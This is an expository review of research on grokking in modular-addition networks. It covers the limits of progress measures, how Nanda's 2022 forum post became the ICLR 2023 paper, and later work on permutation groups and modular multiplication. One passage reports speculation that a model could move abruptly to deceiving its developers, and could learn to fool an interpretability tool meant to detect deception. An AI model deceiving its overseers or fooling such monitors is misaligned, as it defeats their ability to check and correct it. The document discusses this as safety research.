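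Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because a network that had merely been slow to find the general solution would have no reason to abandon it while still training on the same task. The result fits an ongoing competition between memorisation and the general solution, with the outcome depending on the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues' sweep at P = 113, where networks generalised only if they had enough training pairs, is consistent with this. But efficiency doesn't explain every case, because it works through pressure towards small weights, and Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked without regularisation while their weights grew.

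### What the measures can't do

Restricted and excluded loss both require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Nobody would know these frequencies while a run was still in progress. As a workaround, they mention computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which gives broadly similar curves. But this still requires knowing that the network will add with waves, which they learned by analyzing a network that had finished training.

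The measures also apply only to this task. A network that learns a different task has different internal quantities, and someone has to find them by hand before anyone can measure them.

The measures also do not predict the timing of the jump. The excluded loss had been rising for thousands of epochs before the mainline model grokked, and no particular value marks the point where test accuracy rises sharply. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality, a threshold for predicting when the change will come. The end of memorisation does not predict it either, since all five networks finished memorising at about the same time but grokked at different times.

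The evidence for a causal link is also weaker than the definition of a progress measure requires. Deleting waves from a saved copy shows that the copy's answers depend on them, but not that the growth of the circuit caused the later jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), draws this distinction for the repeated-sequence circuit in language models. Olsson and colleagues tested the stronger claim for that circuit by changing the architecture so that a single layer could form it. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the abrupt improvement came earlier. The closest test that Nanda and colleagues have is the run without weight decay, which produced no general circuit and no grokking, but removing weight decay changes much more about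 training than one circuit.

### Attempts at better measures

A measure that didn't depend on the task could be useful on networks that nobody has reverse-engineered. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, looked for one using ordinary classification data. He found grokking outside the range of weight sizes where earlier work expected it, and concluded that weight size often correlates with grokking but doesn't cause it. He proposed three measures that correlated with grokking better than weight size did: how sparse the network's activations are, the entropy of the absolute weights (roughly, how evenly they are spread), and an approximate measure of the complexity of local circuits. A correlation across a finished run doesn't establish causation, and these measures don't show what the network has learned.

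Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that existing measures work because they all indirectly detect one property, the even spacing of the numbers in the embedding. They consider Fourier-based measures needlessly complicated and propose the *main embedding difference*, or MED. If $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$, with $\phi(P)=\phi(0)$, then

$$\text{MED}=\frac1P\sum_{i=0}^{P-1}\lVert\phi(i+1)-\phi(i)\rVert$$

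It takes one line of code and no knowledge of any algorithm. According to Gu and colleagues, it changes almost exactly as the test loss does.

The formula assumes, however, that consecutive numbers should end up close together, and in the mainline model they don't. On the frequency-52 circle, they are 166° apart. If the five circles are equally large, consecutive numbers are about 18% farther apart than in a random embedding of the same overall size. For that network, MED could fall only if the embedding shrank, which the sum of squared weights already measures.

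MED also depends on how the researcher numbers the symbols, though a measure of what a network has learned shouldn't. Since 113 is prime, counting in steps of 8 instead of 1 only relabels the addition task, but it would lower MED for the same trained network by 28%.

Gu and colleagues' second claim concerns the data. Even spacing isn't sufficient for grokking, they argue, because a network can only answer a test pair by imitating a training pair with the same answer nearby. The choice of training pairs then sets an upper limit on test accuracy, which need not be 100%. For training pairs chosen at random, they derive a minimum share $\alpha$ of the table,

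$$\alpha \ge \frac{2\ln P}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs within some distance $n$ of a given pair. The reasoning is short. The chance that none of a pair's $C$ neighbours is in the training set is about $e^{-\alpha C}$, and there are $P^2$ pairs, so complete coverage needs $\alpha C$ to reach about $2\ln P$. With P = 113, counting the pairs fewer than four steps away gives $C=25$ and a minimum of 38%, and fewer than five steps gives $C=41$ and 23%. The 30% on which the mainline model trained lies between the two, so the bound explains little until something else fixes $n$. The distance also relies on the usual order of the numbers, as MED does.

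Gu and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the network that can be used, with some rule, to determine whether a given phenomenon is occurring. This definition is much weaker than Barak and colleagues' because it doesn't require the quantity to change early, which is what would make a measure useful as a warning. Test accuracy itself would qualify.

#### Measuring the shape of the loss

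Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms during training, uses the *local learning coefficient*. It describes how much room there is around a network's current weights to change them without raising the loss. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current value, then for small $\epsilon$, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

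$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A bowl that curves upward in all $d$ directions has $\lambda=d/2$. If the weights can move in many directions at no cost, $\lambda$ is smaller and the network is in effect simpler. Researchers can estimate it by sampling weight settings near the current ones, without knowing what the network computes, so it avoids the dependence on the task that limits excluded loss.

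Barez and colleagues report that in transformers the coefficient changes at the same points as recognisable stages of development. But the researchers had identified those stages separately and matched them to the changes in the coefficient afterwards. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened, and nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour is also retrospective. The evidence from restricted and excluded loss is retrospective too.

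Some forecasts of new abilities succeed, but they mostly extrapolate from behaviour instead of tracking a circuit. Barez and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and used the result to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. Even a good forecast from one run may not hold for another. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random seed and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs deviated substantially.

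The survey also outlines how developers could use a reliable early signal. They would set an acceptable range beforehand, track the signal at each saved copy of the model, change the data or the training when it leaves that range, and then check that the unwanted ability hasn't returned. Studies have demonstrated single steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out all of them at scale.

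## From forum post to conference paper

The "progress measures" in the title of the 2023 paper are restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and Lieberum's August 2022 post had used both as supporting evidence for a different main claim. Between the two versions, the team grew from two people to five, the experiments expanded to many more networks, and much of Nanda's speculation about why networks grok moved to an appendix.

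### The forum post

The work began with Lieberum's minimal network. He reproduced grokking on modular subtraction according to the post's statement of contributions, but on modular addition according to the paper's. The tasks are closely related, since subtracting $b$ is the same as adding $P-b$, so the mismatch matters only for reconstructing the exact order of the experiments.

Nanda did the rest of the work for the post. He had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier. In *Interlude*, an undated notice on his blog, he wrote that he had been taking time off and trying independent research, and that these were his first interesting results. In the post he admitted that he got hooked on the problem while on holiday and worked out the arguments for its relevance to AI safety afterwards. He already knew the tools well from working with Anthropic's interpretability team, where Chris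 Olah mentored him, and he had co-authored the two earlier papers the work relies on most. One sets out a mathematical way to take transformers apart, and the other studies induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence.

The post of 15 August 2022 was an overview. The full analysis, with technical details and many interactive plots, was in a Colab notebook, a web page that combines text with code readers can run. Nanda described this notebook as the paper, and at the end of the post he invited readers to argue that notebooks are a terrible format for papers.

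He ended the post with a long list of follow-up projects, an offer to advise people who took them up, and a notice that he wanted to hire a research assistant. He suggested that newcomers train a transformer on modular subtraction, work out what algorithm it ought to use, and then check the weights.

The FTX regrantor programme paid for the work. It let selected individuals give out money from the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the 2023 paper's acknowledgements list no funder.

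Nanda called the algorithm new, but added in a footnote that he meant new to him, and that a friend had come up with it independently while exploring grokking.

#### Reactions on the forum

Readers commented on the post months before the conference paper appeared. Besides the objections from Kokotajlo and dsj, the comments included a question about the "single basin" hypothesis, which holds that networks trained from different starting points end up in the same valley of the loss once their neurons are put in a matching order. Nanda thought modular addition clearly disproved it, at least for this task. A network can solve the task with any of 56 frequencies, and reordering its neurons can't change which frequencies it uses.

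Another reader suggested training a model on a small dataset until it groks, then continuing on a much larger one. Nanda liked the experiment but doubted that a realistic task has a single amount of data at which a model groks, because different circuits would need different amounts. One commenter called the post some of the most significant alignment work of recent years, but Nanda replied that he wouldn't put it in that category.

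### Publication

The paper appeared on 12 January 2023 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. The site's moderators still screen submissions, and by Nanda's account they had rejected this one twice.

Nanda and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in the proceedings of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which took place in Kigali, Rwanda, from 1 to 5 May 2023. OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's reviewing, gives 1 February 2023 as the publication date and 2 March as the date of the last change. OpenReview labels the paper "notable top 25%", the conference's own site lists it as an in-person oral presentation with a "top 25%" label, and Nanda calls it a spotlight. These are different names for the same distinction.

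### Two headline claims

Nanda's main claim in the post was that grokking is really about phase changes. He used the term for a loss curve that stays roughly flat, drops abruptly, and levels off again. At that stage he preferred to recognise phase changes by eye rather than define them more strictly.

His argument began with a network trained on 95% of the addition table. Its training loss and test loss fell together, but still abruptly. The three other toy tasks behaved the same way, and all four showed grokking once he limited the data and added weight decay. He concluded that grokking is what a phase change looks like when the data is scarce enough that regularisation only slightly favours the general solution. He said he was still confused about grokking, but only because he was confused about phase changes.

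The forum post uses modular addition to explain grokking, and the paper presents grokking as a case study for a more general method. It begins with emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as networks get larger or train for longer. Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers can reverse-engineer what a network has learned to find progress measures that change smoothly even when the ability appears suddenly.

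The paper's contribution statement credits Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, with suggesting the progress-measure frame. The idea was already in the post, where Nanda called excluded loss a progress measure in passing and listed Barak and colleagues' parity task as a possible next experiment. He had also cited Steinhardt's essay on emergence, *More Is Different for AI*. Steinhardt's suggestion made these points central to the paper.

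Shifting the focus from grokking to sudden new abilities made it easier to argue that the work was important. Nanda wrote in the post that grokking is probably not relevant to large models, because they rarely see the same training example twice. Sudden new abilities were already a concern for people who build large models. However, the paper's evidence is further from this motivation, since all of it comes from small networks on artificial tasks.

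The shift between the two published abstracts is smaller. On the ICLR site, Nanda and colleagues end by saying that their work demonstrates that people can fully reverse-engineer trained networks, and that doing so helps explain how the networks train. The arXiv abstract ends with the finding that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a structured mechanism and the later removal of memorised parts. The arXiv ending is more informative because a reader can check it against the training curves.

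### How the claims changed

| Matter | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One in depth, several others looked at informally | One in depth, 31 others with fit statistics |
| Regularisation | Weight decay | Weight decay, dropout and an L1 penalty |
| Excluded loss | Removes one key frequency at a time | Removes all five together, with single frequencies in an appendix |
| Sparsity of the weights | Judged from plots | Gini coefficient |
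| Stages of training | Five, partly overlapping | Three, then a stable period |
| Why networks grok | Main text, marked as speculative | Appendix E |
| Phase changes in large models | A section of its own | Left out |
| Relevance to AI safety | A long discussion | Appendix F, on predicting emergent behaviour |

Several of the paper's additions were already on the post's list of future work. Nanda had suggested training the model with many random seeds to see how consistent the results are, and trying other forms of regularisation, and the paper does both. Other items on the list remained open, including why a network picks its particular frequencies, how it memorises, and what changes near epoch 43,000.

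The paper also tests the explanation more thoroughly. The post's main test uses the five fitted cosines, and a footnote mentions the single-frequency formulas for the neurons. The paper adds the tests that delete single frequencies from the logits and remove the ten directions in $W_L$.

The paper makes a broader claim than the post, based on more networks. In the post, Nanda was fairly confident that he had fully reverse-engineered "this network". The paper's abstract refers to "these networks", and in the one-line summary on OpenReview, Nanda and colleagues write that they reverse-engineer how one-layer transformers implement modular addition. The 31 extra networks support that claim only for transformers trained in much the same way, and Zhong and colleagues later found one-layer transformers that add by a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

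The post is more open than the paper about how certain each part is. Nanda opened its main sections with a note on his confidence. He was confident in the experiments on phase changes, less confident that they applied beyond toy tasks, and he warned that his explanation of grokking "could easily be totally wrong". The paper has no such notes and indicates doubt mostly by where it places material. The explanation of grokking is in an appendix titled "Further speculations on grokking", which readers who stop at the conclusion will miss.

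#### Claims that weakened

Nanda wrote in the post that lowering the weight decay only delays grokking rather than prevents it. He reasoned that any weight decay above zero favours the general circuit, as long as that circuit needs smaller weights than memorising does. The paper's networks for P = 53 don't fit this well, since they generalised only with stronger weight decay. Either the runs with weaker weight decay were too short, or the strength of the weight decay affects which circuit needs smaller weights, which Nanda's argument doesn't cover.

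The account of slingshots also became more tentative. In the post, Nanda wrote that rounding errors did not fully explain the spikes, because rarer and milder ones also appeared in float64 when he trained on random batches. In the paper, Nanda and colleagues speculate that the spikes come from the way Adam handles gradients of very different sizes, and they mention rounding as one possible cause of those differences. This broader explanation is compatible with the float64 spikes.

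#### Material that the paper omits

The post's boldest idea was that phase changes are everywhere. Nanda suggested that each circuit in a large model forms abruptly, and that the overall loss looks smooth because it averages over many circuits that form at different times. His best evidence was that the loss on five-digit addition dropped separately for each digit. Addition of 15-digit numbers produced 16 drops.

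The order of the drops varied between runs, although the first two digits of the answer usually came first. Nanda found this odd because the last digit never involves a carry and so should be the easiest. He also pointed to induction heads, which form during a short part of training in language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and to the chess program AlphaZero, which learned many chess concepts at around the same point in training.

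The paper keeps the plot for five-digit addition but leaves out the conclusion about large models. That was probably sensible, because sudden drops in a few known circuits show that abrupt learning happens, but not that such drops make up most of a large model's smooth loss curve.

Nanda's discussion of AI safety in the post depended partly on this idea. If most circuits appear abruptly, a model might go from never trying to deceive its developers to deceiving them well, without a clumsy stage that testing could catch. He called this highly speculative and noted that deception might rely on many circuits and so develop gradually. He also considered training a model to score well on an interpretability tool that detects deception. He expected the simplest version to fail because the model would learn to fool the tool, and he suggested studying how this happens in the modular-addition network.

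Appendix F of the paper covers a narrower question, which is how interpretability might help predict emergent behaviour. It gives three possibilities:

- Researchers come to understand large models as well as the mainline model, and use parts of each mechanism as progress measures.
- They understand only fragments of large models, and use what they learn from small ones to decide what to measure.
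- They find no explanation that people can follow, and rely on the output of automated tools or on measures that don't depend on the task.

Nanda and colleagues consider the second fairly plausible, since researchers had already used small models in this way to study induction heads.

The paper also omits an experimental result from the post, and its appendices cover only transformers. Nanda reported that a network with one hidden layer and no attention learns the same algorithm. With 256 neurons, it formed a cluster of three to seven neurons for every available frequency. This would have been a useful contrast to the mainline model's five frequencies, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* later reported the same pattern.

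### Who did what

The paper's contribution statement names Nanda as the main researcher. He worked out the algorithm, gathered the main evidence for it, devised restricted and excluded loss, divided training into phases, and found the link between grokking, limited data and phase changes.

Chan shaped the framing and the technical writing. He also introduced the Gini coefficient as a progress measure and analyzed whether the mainline model's results hold for the other networks. Smith ran experiments with different seeds, architectures and training settings. Lieberum contributed to the early stages. Steinhardt helped clarify the argument and edited the text. Adam Gleave and Chengcheng Tan, who are not listed as authors, also helped substantially with the editing.

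Most of the central discoveries date from the post, and the new authors mainly contributed breadth, measurement and presentation. Their part still mattered, because before Smith and Chan's work a sceptic could have said that Nanda had found a quirk of a single network.

### Peer review

Nanda and colleagues submitted the paper to ICLR under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a category that covers AI safety, interpretability, fairness, privacy and ethics. The submission has 11 replies on OpenReview.

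ICLR's reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers and authors are not supposed to know each other's names. The authors had to certify that the submission contained no acknowledgements or links that would identify them. But the forum post, which described the same network and the same five frequencies, had been public under Nanda's and Lieberum's names since August, so any reviewer who had read it would have recognised the work.

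Around the end of 2023, Nanda described the process in a review of his own post. It was his first serious experience of peer review, and he thought it had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he gave most of the credit to Chan's skill. He mentioned no specific objection from a reviewer, so his account doesn't show which changes the reviewers asked for. Some of the additions may well have come before any review, since Nanda had already listed seeds and regularisation as future work.

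He also saw drawbacks. Some of the speculation he found more interesting ended up in Appendix E, and he found peer review and academic conventions tedious and irritating. He was grateful to Chan for doing almost all of that work.

The move to the appendix was also a loss for readers, because Appendix E contains the paper's main attempt to explain why networks grok at all. But the authors say there that the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and the main text is stronger for resting on results that readers can check.

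### Nanda's own assessment

Nanda wrote that he felt insecure about the work for a while before becoming proud of it. He thinks its main achievement was showing that mechanistic interpretability is possible, because it recovered a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He considers the algorithm itself and the grokking findings much less interesting.

He attributed part of the success to his choice of problem, which he called semi-accidental. Many people already wanted to understand grokking, and the network was unusually easy to interpret because it was small and had a clean mathematical task. This combination is rare because problems that many people care about usually involve models that are hard to interpret, while easier problems often interest only interpretability researchers.

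#### Publicity and publication

Nanda reported that the paper had more than 100 citations in under a year and that the work had drawn about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views on Twitter. He thought the paper was the joint first on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine-learning conference, and said that at least one researcher he was mentoring had entered the field because of it. He discounted the citations somewhat, because many authors cite the paper only to show that the field exists. He cared more about how many papers would not exist without it, and named four that he liked, including those on the Pizza algorithm and circuit efficiency.

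He estimated that publication accounted for some of the benefit of drawing people into the field, but probably less than half, and that Twitter did much more to raise awareness of the work. Publication mainly made the work look more legitimate and made it easier to cite. He wasn't sure whether publishing had been worth the effort.

The estimate is a guess, and the influence of Twitter is hard to separate from that of the ICLR submission. If the submission led the authors to write a conventional paper, then even readers who first heard of the work on Twitter may be citing a version that exists partly because of ICLR. Twitter probably reached more people, but academic researchers would have found a notebook and a forum post harder to build on than a paper.

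He was less certain that attracting people to the field was good in itself. He found it plausible that, at the margin, AI safety researchers should put less effort into mechanistic interpretability and more into other approaches. He still thought bringing people in was valuable, partly because many are drawn to interpretability for reasons unrelated to safety and so would not otherwise work on safety.

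#### Where he thinks people overrate it

Nanda's first complaint is that people are too interested in the specific results. His techniques are closely tied to modular addition and Fourier analysis. He did not find them very useful on real models, although he hoped they might help explain how language models add.

He also thinks people are wrong to treat grokking as a key to how language models learn. He describes it as a fragile state that needs just the right settings and very long training on the same data. The sweeps over training data support this. He accepts grokking as a hint that individual circuits form suddenly, but wants much more evidence from real models. He suggests that something like "true reasoning" is more likely to be a mixture of many circuits that form at different times than a single ability that a model suddenly groks.

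He still worries that the work makes interpretability look too easy. Even a one-layer language model is much harder to understand than the modular-addition network. He thinks there is little left to learn from small algorithmic tasks, unless a task captures a property of real models that researchers care about. His own research has moved to language models.

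## Applying the method to other tasks

The procedure Nanda and colleagues used on modular addition does not depend on addition, and other researchers have since tried it on permutations, multiplication, image generation and arithmetic in language models. Some parts carried over easily, while others needed new mathematics or failed.

### The procedure in six steps

1. Train a small network on an exact task until it gets held-back examples right, and save copies along the way.
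2. Run the trained network on every possible input and record its internal activity. Balcells did this for all 12,769 pairs with TransformerLens, a software library that stores every intermediate value.
3. Find a basis in which the weights and activations have only a few large terms.
4. Work out what each part computes from those terms, and check this against the weights that connect the parts.
5. Delete everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right, then delete only what should be essential, and compare the losses.
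6. Turn the essential part into a measure, and compute it for every saved copy.

The second step limits the method to tasks with few possible inputs. The third step is the hardest to generalize. For addition, periodic patterns in the heatmaps suggested the Fourier basis, but heatmaps for another task can look like noise until someone finds the right mathematics.

### Permutations and other finite groups

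A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members to give a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. Order makes no difference in that group, but it can change the result when combining permutations. Power and colleagues' task uses S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs.

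Three research groups have tried to explain how a network learns group multiplication. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts permutations into subsets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two explanations.

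All three explanations also apply to S₃, the group of six permutations of three objects, where the numbers are small enough to check by hand. Let $x$ swap objects 1 and 2, and let $y$ swap objects 2 and 3. The product $xy$ applies $y$ first and then $x$, so it sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

#### Matrices

Put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix $\rho(g)$ can carry out. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation:

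$$\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$$

Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller independent blocks, and every finite group has finitely many irreducible ones.

In Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm, the embeddings look up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, the neurons multiply them, and the output layer scores each candidate $z$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})\big)=\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$$

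Here $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $z$ is the right answer, the two cancel and leave the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. A reflection has a trace of 0, and a rotation by a third of a turn has a trace of −1.

Modular addition is a special case. Its matrices are rotations by the angle $w_k a$, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the Clock's score. Each frequency is one irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) explains that a group in which order doesn't matter needs only one-dimensional representations, which are single complex numbers like the arrows in Zhao's notation. A group in which order matters also needs larger ones, because matrices, unlike numbers, can give different products in different orders.

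The idea came from a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection between representations and S₅. Chughtai and colleagues then repeated Nanda and colleagues' steps on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention. The network used two representations of S₅. The sign representation is 1 if the permutation is made up of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that shuffle five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, as the 2 × 2 matrices shuffle the corners of the triangle.

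The evidence resembles that for the mainline model:

- Traces from the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions: 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign.
- Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked on the standard representation, seven worked on the sign, and two never fired.
- Deleting the standard representation of the product from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 for guessing.

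They also replaced the relevant neuron activity with exact matrix entries, and the loss fell by 70%. But they did not show how ReLU neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. The product $\rho(xy)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, most of which reflected $x$ or $y$ alone.

The S₅ run also went through the same three phases, as measured by restricted and excluded loss. In a separate run, the network grokked in two stages because it learned different representations at different times.

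#### Cosets

Stander and colleagues plotted the neurons' inputs and noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few values. These values sorted the permutations into cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a subgroup divides a larger group. In S₃, the permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. One of its cosets contains the two permutations that send 1 to 2, and another contains the two that send 1 to 3.

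A single neuron can detect such a coset. For example, to check whether $xy$ sends 1 to 2, a neuron can use the values −1, 0 and 1 for objects 1, 2 and 3. Its input is the value of the object to which $y$ sends 1, minus the value of the object that $x$ sends to 2. If these are the same object, $xy$ sends 1 to 2 and the difference is zero. Otherwise the difference is nonzero, and the neuron fires if it is positive. The output layer then lowers the logits of the candidates that send 1 to 2, because the answer cannot be one of them. On S₅, one of Stander and colleagues' example neurons works in the same way, with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

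They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the 720 permutations of six objects. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (156 for S₅, 1,455 for S₆) for the one whose cosets fitted best. The cosets explained some of the variation in more than 99.2% of the neurons, and nearly all of it in most. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

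Stander and colleagues then changed the S₅ networks in ways that should matter or not matter if the coset explanation is right.

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
| Flip the sign of one input's signal | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

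Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value improved the network. A ReLU discards negative differences, so the network needs a second neuron of opposite sign to catch them, while a single neuron with an absolute value can handle both signs. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict this improvement. Except for the sign representation, they found no table of representation matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the neurons. The logits still correlate with traces, which they explained by showing that permutations that share many cosets also have high traces.

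#### Joining the two accounts

Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described the neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They worked with the points that the matrices shuffle, such as the corners of the triangle, and call them a ρ-set. In their circuit, there is one neuron for every pair of points $b$ and $b'$, and every neuron uses the same direction $a$:

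$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^T\rho(z)b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^T\rho(x)a-a^T\rho(y)b'\big]$$

Projecting the points onto $a$ gives each object its number, such as −1, 0 and 1 above. The ReLU is then the coset neuron, and the factor in front of it lowers the logit of every candidate $z$ that sends $b'$ to $b$. There are nine neurons for S₃. The table applies the matrix algorithm and Wu and colleagues' formula to the example. Its first column lists where each candidate sends 1, 2 and 3, and its third gives the total output of the neurons that lower that candidate's logit.

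| Candidate | Trace | Output against it | Logit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

At least one neuron penalizes every candidate except the right answer. For any candidate, the three differences between the objects' numbers add up to zero, because each object is counted once on each side. The differences are all zero for the right answer, but a wrong candidate has at least one non-zero difference, so one of them must be positive and pass through the ReLU. The nine neurons never compute a trace, yet their logits have a correlation of 0.89 with the traces, so a good match with traces could not show that a network multiplies matrices.

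The formula also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on S₅. The networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both use matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the product, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

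#### What decided between them

Interventions did not settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results were in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the fact that they didn't was weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, the method that Gross and colleagues had tried on the task of finding the largest of four numbers. They trained 100 networks on S₅ and measured how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. Proofs using only cosets guaranteed no accuracy for any network. Proofs using ρ-sets guaranteed 50.4% on average, with guarantees near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Checking a network with ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input.

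Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction $a$ differed between neurons, and those networks had larger weights and a higher loss. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points, and Wu and colleagues think these networks may be doing the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues found in modular addition. All the networks passed the earlier tests for representations and cosets, so Wu and colleagues count these failures in favour of the method, which found problems that those tests had missed.

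The ρ-set account is the most complete of the three, but it covers only about half the networks, all of them trained on S₅. The guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account, because a better translation of that account into a proof might give a higher guarantee.

#### Which representations a network learns

Chughtai and colleagues used mathematical groups to test universality, the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits for similar tasks. They trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each. They found that every network learned circuits from the same family, but networks differed in which ones they learned. They call this weak universality, as opposed to a strong version in which every network learns the same circuits.

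The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. For the transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the average loss was 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ for the full networks but 0.021 when only the key representations were kept. For addition modulo 118, keeping only the key representations raised the loss to 0.255. On S₅ and S₆, it lowered the loss. One bad run in four could produce the high averages, but the measurements do not show that the key representations are always sufficient.

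*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) derives the basis from the group before training, which for modular addition gives the Fourier basis. It also tests whether the grokking delay is the time a network takes to find the right subspace. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies theoretically how networks learn representations for any finite group. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out only after training which representations a network has learned, and that these vary with the random seed.

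### Modular multiplication and the wrong basis

Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition, but researchers who looked inside networks were still misled. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on multiplication and reported that the networks used all the Fourier frequencies. Doshi and colleagues constructed weights for the task that also needed every frequency, although their formulas contained the discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

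Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. For example, 3⁷ is 40 and 3⁸ is 7, so 40 times 7 is 3¹⁵, which is 54. The powers repeat every 112 exponents, so multiplying two of these numbers is the same as adding their discrete logarithms modulo 112.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) used Nanda and colleagues' architecture and training settings and changed only the task. The network memorised its training pairs by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then took the Fourier transform twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once sorted by exponent.

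| Measure | Usual order | Sorted by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's strength at its main frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

Both columns describe the same weights. A wave in the exponent looks scrambled when plotted against the number itself, because each step in the exponent multiplies the number by 3, which jumps around the range. The earlier finding of a dense spectrum was accurate, but the spectrum was dense because of the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. A dense result may only mean that nobody has tried the right basis, though a sparse result in some basis is good evidence of structure.

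The four frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 makes exactly half a turn with each step in the exponent, so it only separates even exponents, which correspond to the perfect squares modulo 113, from odd ones, much as the sign separates even permutations from odd ones. Addition modulo an odd prime has no such frequency, but the exponents here are added modulo 112, which is even.

Nguyen's measurements don't fully support the name "Discrete-Log Clock". The neurons' heatmaps show diagonal stripes, which indicate waves in the sum of the exponents, but Nguyen reports no ablations and no test that would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The evidence for the waves is stronger. Nguyen found them for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of random seeds at 113. It is not known what the networks learned with the other seeds. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), which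 studied grokking with several measurements at once, had earlier suggested reordering by discrete logarithm as a next step for operations other than addition.

### Adding with pictures

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, applied the procedure to a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two handwritten letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate image classifier then identified the letter it drew.

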